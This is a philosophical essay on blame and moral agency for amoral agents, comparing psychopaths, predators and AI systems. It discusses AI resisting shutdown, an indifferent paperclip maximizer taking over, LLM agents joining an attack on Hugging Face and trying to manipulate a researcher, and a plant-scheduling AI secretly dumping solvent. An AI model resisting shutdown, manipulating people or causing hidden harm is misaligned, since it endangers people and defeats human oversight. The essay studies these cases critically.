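Daniel Dennett offered a more general defence of goal words. He distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses the laws of physics, for example to predict where a dropped stone will land. From the design stance, one assumes that a thing will work as its makers intended, so an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it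 will act accordingly. Nobody could beat a chess computer by calculating the voltages in its circuits, but a player can often predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

Dennett thought that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. Many philosophers think a real believer needs more. Either way, predicting a system's behaviour successfully in one setting doesn't justify applying to it every prediction we would make about a person. Boudry notes that no chess program resists being unplugged just before it delivers mate, although it can't win once it is off. He concludes that its goal is tied to the game in a way that human goals are not.

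This example shows less than he wants because the program has no information about plugs and can only move chess pieces. It can't show how a system would behave if it knew about its off switch and could act on that knowledge. Boudry advises giving AIs goals that apply only while they are running and that include a rule against resisting shutdown. Yudkowsky's colleagues looked for such a rule but didn't find one.

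Some writers on AI doubt that "agent" is a good scientific category. They say agency isn't a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects divisions in the world and not just human interests. Gold is a natural kind. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which helps explain why all pure gold has the same density and melting point, so a chemist who tests one sample learns about every other. But people, chess programs and LLMs arrive at their actions by very different processes. On this view, calling them all agents is a convenient summary, much as Parfit thought talk of "the same person" summarizes other facts about memories and bodies.

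Others answer that evolution and reinforcement learning both tend to produce systems that steer towards outcomes, and that science has many useful categories with unclear boundaries. "Predator", for example, covers spiders, sharks and some plants. An ecologist can still infer that removing the predators from an island will probably let their prey multiply, but not that all predators look after their young.

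The word "agent" probably works the same way. We can expect a strongly goal-directed system to work around obstacles, but what else it cares about depends on how it came to exist. So neither a cat's indifference to mice nor a mother's love for her child is much evidence of what an AI cares about, even though all three are agents.

Goal words can also be useful when nobody takes them literally. In one story, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. This description had no effect on the uranium, but descriptions of AI might affect how AI systems behave, because LLMs learn from what people write. If enough people describe AIs as ruthless predators, some systems may learn to act that way. This is speculative, but it is a reason to take more care when describing AIs than when describing snakes.

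### Design, responsibility and choice

The table below gives the conclusion that each comparison best supports and a difference that is easy to overlook.

| Comparison | What it supports | What people may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive species | A newcomer can do great harm without malice where nothing is ready for it | Developers can test an AI before they release it |
| Wild evolution | Competition can spread traits that nobody wanted | People still decide which systems to copy |
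| Domestic animals | Selection can produce gentleness if the selectors want it and can recognise it | They may favour good concealment by mistake |
| Gorillas, bees and horses | A weaker party's safety depends on what a stronger one needs | People can decide how strong to make the other party |
| Parasites | Dependence gives a reason both to preserve people and to manipulate them | An AI may be able to end its dependence |
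| Cancer | Cooperation among many copies needs policing | A planner would foresee the death of its host |

These conclusions are about what would follow if a capable AI were indifferent, or about how competition might make it indifferent. None of them amounts to the claim that a capable AI must be ruthless.

Comparing AIs to wild organisms can also make a decision look like a natural event. No one designed the brown tree snake, and whoever loaded the cargo it travelled in probably didn't know it was there. But designers choose an AI's training, managers approve its release and customers decide what to use it for. Hendrycks describes AIs as an invasive species to persuade these people to act, but a company whose agent had broken into a hospital's computers could use the same words to avoid blame.

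The snake couldn't have spared the birds out of concern for them, and the fluke couldn't have considered whether to use the ant. Current AI systems can at least produce such considerations and sometimes act in line with them, as when one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. That agent may have been imitating a scrupulous person, but a tapeworm isn't capable of such imitation.

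## What can be blamed, what is only bad, and what may be resisted

A person who calls a machine a psychopath, or a company a parasite, usually means to condemn it as well as describe it. Some kinds of condemnation make sense only for agents that others can hold to moral requirements.

### Four judgements

A nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because a pharmacist put the wrong label on the bottle, and the patient dies. The outcome is bad. Philosophers disagree about whether her act was wrong, since she killed someone but did everything anyone could reasonably ask of her. Either way, she isn't blameworthy. If the label was right and she didn't read it because she wanted to go home early, she acted wrongly and others may fairly hold it against her, though hardly anyone would call her evil. People might call her evil if she had switched the bottles to watch the patient die.

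An outcome is bad if things go badly for someone, but an act is wrong only if moral requirements apply to the agent. The agent is blameworthy if, in addition, others may fairly hold the act against it, for instance by resenting it. "Evil" usually describes a whole character, or an act far worse than ordinary wrongdoing. Bennett points out in *Accountability (II)* that we regret many events, including some human actions, and that blaming the person who acted is a further step. A person can also be blameworthy when no bad outcome follows, as a nurse who switched the bottles would be even if a colleague noticed in time.

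The table applies these judgements to the five test cases.

| Case | Bad outcome? | Wrong act? | Blameworthy agent? | Evil agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer that turns the earth into factories | Yes, about as bad as possible | Only if it is a moral agent | In dispute | Only if great harm is enough |
| Cat that plays with a mouse | Yes, for the mouse | No | No | No |
| Virus that kills rabbits | Yes, for the rabbits | No | No | No |
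| Psychopath who injures someone for money | Yes | Yes, on most views | In dispute | In dispute |
| Company that knowingly poisons a river | Yes | Yes | Some of its people are, and perhaps the company too | Possibly some of its people |

The company is easier to judge than the psychopath because it contains people who can understand what is wrong with poisoning a river. Some philosophers hold that a corporation is a moral agent in its own right. Semler (2025) notes in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a corporation isn't conscious as a group but has conscious members. Blaming the company seems reasonable if it has some way of hearing objections and changing course, as long as the manager who approved the dumping doesn't escape blame.

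The psychopath and the paperclip maximizer are both hard cases for blame because each can choose a harmful plan knowing whom it will hurt, yet may be unable to treat that hurt as a reason against the plan.

### The case against blaming an amoral agent

The argument against blaming amoral agents is that blame is fair only if an agent can recognise moral reasons and respond to them, which an amoral agent can't do. By this argument, blaming an amoral agent is unfair, or at least misplaced.

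The classic support for the first premise is *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963). Strawson begins with how much people care about one another's attitudes toward them. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it with contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you don't resent the accident. Strawson thinks resentment rests on a demand that other people show us some goodwill, or at least don't treat us with malice or indifference. Indignation rests on the same demand made on behalf of others, and guilt on the same demand made of ourselves.

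Two sorts of plea can soften resentment. "He didn't know" and "someone pushed him" suggest that the man's attitude was acceptable after all, so you go on expecting goodwill from him as you would from anyone. "He's only a child" suggests instead that you shouldn't demand goodwill from him in the usual way. You then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see him as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. You may still fear him, pity him or even love him. But "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and you may negotiate but not reason with him. Strawson thinks people with no moral sense at all also call for this attitude.

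This describes an encounter with a paperclip maximizer quite well. People might offer it metal in return for their lives, or try to cut off its power, but telling it to be ashamed would be pointless.

Resentment is partly a response to indifference, and the paperclip maximizer is completely indifferent. It therefore seems odd that an agent that always ignores everyone's pain should be resented less than a man who ignores yours once. The best answer is that a demand needs someone who could take it up. Even if a thunderstorm is louder than your neighbour, you can demand quiet only from your neighbour.

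Strawson also treats these attitudes as natural human reactions that need no general justification from outside. But he allows people to correct a reaction in light of what its target is, so the fact that people blame robots doesn't settle whether robots deserve it. *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (Letras Libres, 2023) reports that some studies find people tend to assign a degree of responsibility to autonomous robots. People also get angry at a chair after stubbing a toe on it, then drop the anger when they think about what a chair is.

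The second premise depends on what it means to be unable to respond. David Shoemaker argues that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons, and therefore not criminally responsible. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, replies that "insensitive" is ambiguous. It could mean that a psychopath isn't aware of a moral reason, or that he is aware of it but isn't moved by it. The second seems too easy an excuse. If a landlord knows that his tenants are freezing and doesn't care, his indifference doesn't excuse him, because it is the fault we blame him for. For Shoemaker's argument to work, the person must be *incapable* of caring; it isn't enough that he never does.

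### Whether psychopaths are to blame

*Responsibility status of the psychopath* describes two camps. One holds that an agent is responsible if it can reason about what to do and govern itself accordingly. The other also requires that the agent can grasp and respond to moral reasons. Philosophers often discuss psychopaths because psychopaths, as usually described, meet the first standard but fail the second.

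Gary Watson takes a middle position by separating two kinds of responsibility. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses what he is like, and he is accountable for it if others may fairly demand something better of him and blame him for falling short. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a driver who fails to see a pedestrian because he is looking at himself in the mirror. This reveals his vanity, but whether he is criminally negligent is a further question. Watson thinks a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him, so it is accurate to call him cruel. But he denies that psychopaths are accountable, because they can't take part in making and responding to moral demands.

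Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar view in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* and offers an experiment in support. In most people, a word such as "murder" triggers a negative response in under a second, too fast to control. Sinnott-Armstrong and his collaborators found that this effect was much weaker or absent in prisoners who scored high on psychopathy, although they responded normally to unpleasant things unrelated to morality. He concludes that psychopaths can state moral rules without appreciating them. Many insanity defences depend on whether the defendant could appreciate that the act was wrong, so he thinks courts should find psychopaths not guilty by reason of insanity and then confine them securely for management and treatment.

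The experiment shows that something is missing from their automatic reactions, but it does not show that they are unable to appreciate wrongness. A judge who has heard hundreds of murder cases might also stop reacting to the word "murder" while still understanding that murder is wrong.

Matthew Talbert defends blaming psychopaths in *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008). He grants that a psychopath can't form a judgement with moral content, such as "your moral standing is no reason for me to hold back". But a psychopath can judge that "your pain is no reason for me to hold back", and Talbert thinks acting on this judgement expresses enough contempt to justify resentment.

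Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to test arguments like this. Psychlops can judge only what tastes good and how to get it. If it eats you, its behaviour implies that your death doesn't matter, but Watson thinks it is too simple to be malicious and is only ferocious. A human psychopath is far more sophisticated. He lives among other people as a colleague or relative, and can oppose what someone wants precisely because that person wants it. Watson therefore thinks psychopaths can be malicious, although he doesn't think they are accountable.

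The philosopher Dana Nelkin doubts that sophistication makes the difference. She thinks a psychopath who can't see anyone's interests as reasons fails to show respect, but that this falls short of disrespect. She imagines a psychopath who happens to enjoy seeing other people have a good time. He does nothing for their sake, so she wouldn't call him kind. By the same standard, she argues, a psychopath who happens to enjoy other people's pain isn't cruel.

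The two cases may be less alike than Nelkin's argument requires. Kindness means wanting someone's good for that person's sake, and her cheerful psychopath doesn't want this. Cruelty may require only wanting someone to suffer, and the other psychopath does want that. Even so, people might feel something close to gratitude towards the cheerful psychopath. Many people sincerely thank a host who says the party was a pleasure to give.

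In *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), Neil Levy argues that the question is how much blame psychopaths deserve. Adapting an idea of Nomy Arpaly's, he grades actions by their moral content. An action has most content when the agent responds to moral reasons, less when the agent knows of them but disregards them, and least when the agent doesn't register them at all. Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned the rules of a foreign community but doesn't think they bind her. Suppose a psychopath in a slave-owning society breaks a local rule by failing to help catch an escaped slave. He deserves no moral credit, since the slave's freedom means nothing to him. Levy says that breaking a good rule is no different from the psychopath's point of view, so it deserves little blame.

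Talbert could answer that even the psychopath can see a difference between the cases. He hurts nobody by staying at home during the hunt, but when he hits a petrol station attendant with a piece of wood, as Hare's robber did, he knows that he is causing pain and treats it as irrelevant. The victim can resent him for this without supposing that he ever thought about a rule.

Levy's second argument rests on evidence that many psychopaths have trouble vividly imagining their own past and future. Part of the harm in killing someone is that it ends plans that stretch over years. Levy thinks that someone who can hardly picture a life with such plans can't intend that harm. One psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. But Levy notes that some psychopaths plan successfully for years, and they may not have this excuse. A machine that ran companies for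 decades wouldn't have the excuse either, at least not for the same reason.

Unlike the psychopaths in philosophers' examples, the offenders in Meffert's brain-scanning study responded much more normally to other people's experiences when the researchers asked them to try. If many psychopaths can respond to others but seldom bother to, the second premise is only partly true of them, and they deserve some blame, though perhaps less than someone to whom sympathy comes easily. Holding them to account may also improve their behaviour, and it reminds everyone else of the rule. But these practical benefits would be reasons to act as if we blamed a psychopath even if he could not respond to blame at all.

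### A machine that can state the reasons

A psychopath can list the moral reasons for sparing a mouse, but a cat has no idea that there are any. The scheduling program at the chemical plant is like the cat. Even if it correctly predicts that the townspeople will fall ill, it has no representation of wrongdoing. An LLM is harder to classify because it can explain at length why poisoning a river is wrong, and the models in Li and colleagues' simulated jobs usually condemned their own misconduct when asked.

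Carissa Véliz would put all of these systems outside morality. In *Moral zombies* (2021), she adapts the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms are similar, though they duplicate only some human behaviour. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says the woman's sore arms are only part of an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because it has no idea what sore arms feel like. People can reprogram the robot, but they can't persuade it with good reasons.

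Véliz uses this to revise a widely used classification by James Moor. Moor counts a cash machine as an "implicit" ethical agent, since its designers built it with ethics in mind. "Explicit" ethical agents can identify ethical problems and work out what to do about them, and "full" ones also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Véliz thinks the last two categories are one, because only something that can feel could do what an explicit ethical agent does.

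The claim that one must know pain to understand what is wrong with inflicting it seems too strong. People born unable to feel physical pain can presumably still understand that they shouldn't break someone's arm. But they know fear, grief and disappointment, which may be enough for them to understand this, while an unfeeling machine would have no such experience to draw on.

Semler argues that a moral agent doesn't need consciousness. She defines a moral agent as one that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This requires the capacities to act, to have moral concepts, to respond to moral reasons and to understand them. She asks whether each capacity depends on felt experience. Action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but a woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher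 can want a marker to write on the board without any particular sensation of wanting. Having concepts requires being able to recombine them, so an agent that can think "dogs are cute" and "cats are scary" can also think "cats are cute". This too seems possible without feeling, as does having an abstract moral concept such as equality.

Semler argues that someone could in principle build a system with these capacities, not that any existing system has them. But her argument suggests a more useful test than whether a system is conscious, namely whether moral reasons affect what it does. Some LLM agents do better on this test than Véliz's robot. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent dropped its plan to write to a researcher after another agent objected that this would be manipulative. Véliz could say that the objection worked as an instruction, not as a reason. But if a system changes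 its plans in response to good moral objections, ignores bad ones, and does this in situations unlike any in its training, it is hard to say what else responding to a reason would involve, apart from feeling something.

So a system that can state moral reasons but is never moved by them knows about as much as the psychopath does, and more than the cat. It may still be less blameworthy than the psychopath, who may have a capacity for sympathy that he isn't using. If nothing in the system could make it hold back because of what it knows, it satisfies the second premise of the argument against blame better than any human does. A system that is sometimes moved by moral reasons is a better candidate for blame, because when it ignores them it fails to do something it apparently can do.

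Even then, it may be unclear whom to blame. A person who has done wrong can remember it, apologise and try to change. An LLM agent may run for only a few hours and keep no memory of what it did, while thousands of other agents use the same model. Its developers can train the model to behave better, but Strawson would call this management, and the agent that did the harm may no longer exist to answer for it.

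### Words that carry a verdict

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a 2008 paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," but you are made of atoms that it could use for something else. The sentence corrects the expectation that a dangerous machine would be angry. Readers sometimes also take it to mean that the machine would be innocent because it bears no grudge.

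A lack of hatred can't be what makes an AI innocent. Suppose a developer who wants a car park demolishes a building, knowing that a family is asleep inside. He doesn't hate them, and would have been just as happy if they had been away. Most people would still think him monstrous. If the AI is less to blame than he is, that is because he could have cared about the family and the AI couldn't have.

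The words people use for agents without conscience differ in how much they imply. "Indifferent" implies the least. It means only that something gives no weight to others, so it can describe even the sea. "Ruthless" adds a willingness to use any means that works. It isn't always a condemnation, though it sounds like one, since a ruthless chess program can sacrifice only pieces. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that in principle he would even be happy with a ruthless AI as "emperor of the universe", if it pursued a wonderful future for everyone. But he thinks trying to build one would be extremely dangerous, partly because its makers might have to define such a future without leaving any loopholes.

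"Callous" originally meant hardened, like skin. It suggests that an agent ought to feel something for others but is insensitive. The word suits a psychopath or a doctor who jokes in front of a dying patient, but we wouldn't call a cat callous. When Byrnes writes of an AI's "callous indifference", "callous" adds an accusation that his argument doesn't need. "Malicious" means wanting harm to come to someone. The paperclip maximizer doesn't want that, but a psychopath sometimes does, and an AI that had learned spite from human writing might too.

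Philosophers disagree about what "evil" means. In *The Atrocity Paradigm* (2002), Claudia Card defines evils as foreseeable, intolerable harms that result from culpable wrongdoing. On this definition, a blameless machine couldn't do evil even if it killed everyone, though its builders might have. Others use the word for anything terrible enough. People who call an AI evil should probably say which sense they mean, because a listener who takes the word as a claim about guilt may reject it and then overlook the danger.

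Innocent-looking words can mislead in the same way. Véliz quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's phrase "linguistic Trojan horses" for terms that bring in human ideas unnoticed. Someone who reads that a weapon "chooses" its targets may start to think the weapon decided to kill, and forget the officer who switched it on.

### Where responsibility goes

Philosophers and theologians have long divided bad things into moral evil, which comes from the wrongdoing of responsible agents, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. A cat's treatment of a mouse is natural evil, if it is evil at all. Harm by an amoral AI doesn't fit easily in either category. The AI might choose a plan knowing that it would kill people, and in that sense the harm would be as deliberate as murder. Yet if the argument against blame is right, the AI would be no guiltier than an earthquake. Unlike an earthquake, though,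 the AI would exist only because people had made it, and they could be to blame for the harm, as a dam's owners are when it bursts after they ignored the cracks.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders once proposed "artificial evil" as a third category. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that a program can be a moral agent without a mind if it interacts with its surroundings, acts without direct prompting, and can change its own rules. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which can be the source of a good deed whatever it understands. On their view such a program is accountable but not responsible. By "accountable" they mean that the program is the source of the harm, so people may properly correct, disconnect or delete it. This differs from Watson's sense, which includes being open to blame. Responsibility would also require the intentions and understanding that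 make praise and blame appropriate.

This is useful after an accident, because engineers can look for the program that caused the harm without first settling whether it has a mind. But they can do so without calling the program "moral". Engineers also trace crashes to faulty valves and replace them, and Véliz points out that a tornado can move without human help but isn't any kind of agent. Her practical concern is who must answer for the damage. If AIs are moral agents, people should presumably sue them, jail them and give them rights. Otherwise, someone else has to take responsibility for what they do.

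In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that there may be nobody suitable to blame for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for a machine's behavior only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted or prevented, so it would be unfair to blame them. It would also be pointless to blame the machine.

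AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a gap of this kind from the ordinary difficulty of finding out which of several people made a mistake. Many apparent gaps are probably cases of that ordinary difficulty. Suppose the scheduling program at the chemical plant learns to pour solvent through a hidden pipe. Nobody told it to, and the programmer, the manager and the supplier may each have had good reason to think that someone else was checking. That makes the blame hard to divide, but one or more of them may still deserve some.

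The main reply to Matthias is that people can be held responsible for releasing something unpredictable. In many countries the keeper of a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes even if he had built a good fence. He can't defend himself by saying that nobody can foresee what a tiger will do, because that was the reason to be careful. Similarly, a company that deploys an agent without knowing what it will do can be at fault for risking other people's safety, even if it couldn't have foreseen the particular injury. Letras Libres reports that critics often see attempts to hold machines responsible as a clumsy way to take responsibility off the companies and people behind them.

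The reply doesn't close every gap, because someone can owe compensation without being to blame. If everyone took proper care and an AI still killed someone, the law could make its maker compensate the family, but there might be no one the family could fairly resent. The philosopher John Danaher has called this a "retribution gap", and he worries that people who want someone to punish will pick a scapegoat. Having no one to blame is a real loss, though families already face it after some accidents that don't involve machines.

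All of these arrangements take effect after the harm. They would be useless if the harm were as large as the one Byrnes and Yudkowsky fear, because no court would be left to hear the case. For such a risk, people have to judge the makers by the chances they take rather than by the outcome, much as the police stop a drunk driver before he hits anyone.

### Stopping a bear

We don't need to blame a bear before stopping it from mauling a camper. The same is true of a man who attacks strangers because he is delirious. The law generally allows his victims to defend themselves, although a court may later find that he wasn't responsible. The harm they would otherwise suffer and the lack of a gentler way to prevent it justify the defence.

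Innocence matters more when the threat is a person. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff while you are lying on your deck below. He will survive the fall but crush you to death. You can save yourself only by moving an awning, which will deflect him and kill him. Thomson thinks you may do it, because he will otherwise violate your right not to be killed. Jeff McMahan answers that a falling man, like a falling stone, violates nobody's rights, and that he has done nothing to lose his own right not to be killed. If McMahan is right, you need some other justification, such as saving many more lives than you take.

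Defence against a paperclip maximizer would be justified because nearly everyone's life would be at stake. The maximizer may not even have rights. People could therefore agree that they may disable it while disagreeing about whether it is a moral agent, whether moral facts exist, and whether its behaviour is natural.

People could also use threats and penalties, since an amoral agent responds to them. Letras Libres observes that people sometimes punish animals for their behaviour without holding them morally responsible. A dog trainer who scolds a puppy for chewing a shoe is trying to stop it from chewing another. With a clever machine, this works only for behaviour the trainer can observe.

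Going out of one's way to protect strangers from blameless attackers is a different matter from defending oneself or one's neighbour. Philosophers have argued about this mostly in the case of predators. Tom Regan holds in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that a sheep has a right to respectful treatment. Critics said that this view would require people to protect sheep from wolves. He replied that wolves aren't moral agents and can't violate the sheep's rights, so people don't have the duty to stop them that they would have if a person were violating someone's rights.

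Dale Jamieson objected that people have duties to help even when nobody's rights are at stake. If a boulder is rolling towards a hiker, a bystander should shout a warning, whether a murderer pushed it or it came loose. Regan later accepted a general duty to help those in danger, but thought that wild animals can usually manage without human help. That argument depends on the animals' abilities rather than on the innocence of wolves.

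In *The Meat Eaters* (2010), McMahan starts from the suffering of prey and argues that if people could gradually replace carnivorous species with plant-eating ones, without doing more harm than they prevented, they would have a moral reason to do it. He doesn't think they know how, and an attempt made in ignorance could be a disaster. Many readers found the proposal absurd or arrogant, and people with the attitude Carlsmith calls "green" would resist it. But one can reject the project and still accept that a gazelle's pain counts against what the hyena does. Most of the objections are about what intervention would lead to or destroy, and few depend on the idea that pain doesn't matter when its cause is innocent.

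Harm by a blameless agent therefore gives others a reason to intervene, and the strength of that reason depends on how much harm intervening would do. Stopping predators would do a lot. A lion that can't hunt will starve, and an ecosystem that loses its predators may fill with hungry deer. An AI that nobody has built yet has no needs, and no ecosystem depends on it, so deciding not to build a ruthless one deprives it of nothing. People would lose the benefits they hoped to get from it, though, and those could be large. Intervening might also do more harm once the machine was running hospitals and power stations, or if it turned out to be something that people could wrong.

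### Whether the agent itself can be wronged

People can have duties to an agent that is unable to have duties itself, such as a newborn baby or a cat. A psychopath who really could not respond to moral reasons would still have a claim not to be tortured. Under a strict contract theory, he might lack this claim because he keeps no agreements, but a baby would then lack it too.

Whether an AI has interests that count is therefore a separate question from whether it has a conscience. Most philosophers who discuss it look first for sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. Véliz sees no good evidence that algorithms are sentient, and says we needn't ask an algorithm's permission before changing or ending it, because it doesn't care about its own existence. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance that some AI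 systems will soon be conscious. They also consider whether an agent with its own goals and plans might matter morally even if it felt nothing.

On that second view, a paperclip maximizer could be a moral patient just because it wants something. This seems hard to believe if the system feels nothing, because it is unclear for whom things would go badly if it made no paperclips. If it felt frustrated when its plans failed, that would be bad, and it might be bad on an enormous scale if the machine ran a billion copies of itself. The machine still wouldn't be entitled to the earth, because people's interests count too, and wanting something strongly doesn't give anyone the right to kill for it.

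It would affect how people should resist. Someone who has to stop an innocent attacker should do it with as little harm as possible. Unlike someone facing a bear, engineers can halt an AI and store it until they know more about what it is. They would also have reason not to create an agent if they knew they would have to thwart its desires.

Carlsmith takes up this mixture of danger and concern in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). He grants that building something like a second species more powerful than humans is frightening, but he doesn't want fear to be the only response, because a new kind of mind might be a fellow creature as well as a threat. One of his examples is Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them. In October 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his companion, Amie Huguenard. The director Werner Herzog, who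 made a film from Treadwell's recordings, saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only "the overwhelming indifference of nature".

Treadwell's mistake was to expect the bears to return his affection, and Carlsmith doesn't think gentleness requires that expectation. Herzog may have been right about what the bears felt for Treadwell, but an animal that cares nothing for people can still suffer and have a life that matters to it. When rangers came to recover the bodies, they shot a large male bear that approached them. One can think they were right to shoot and still count the bear's death as a loss.
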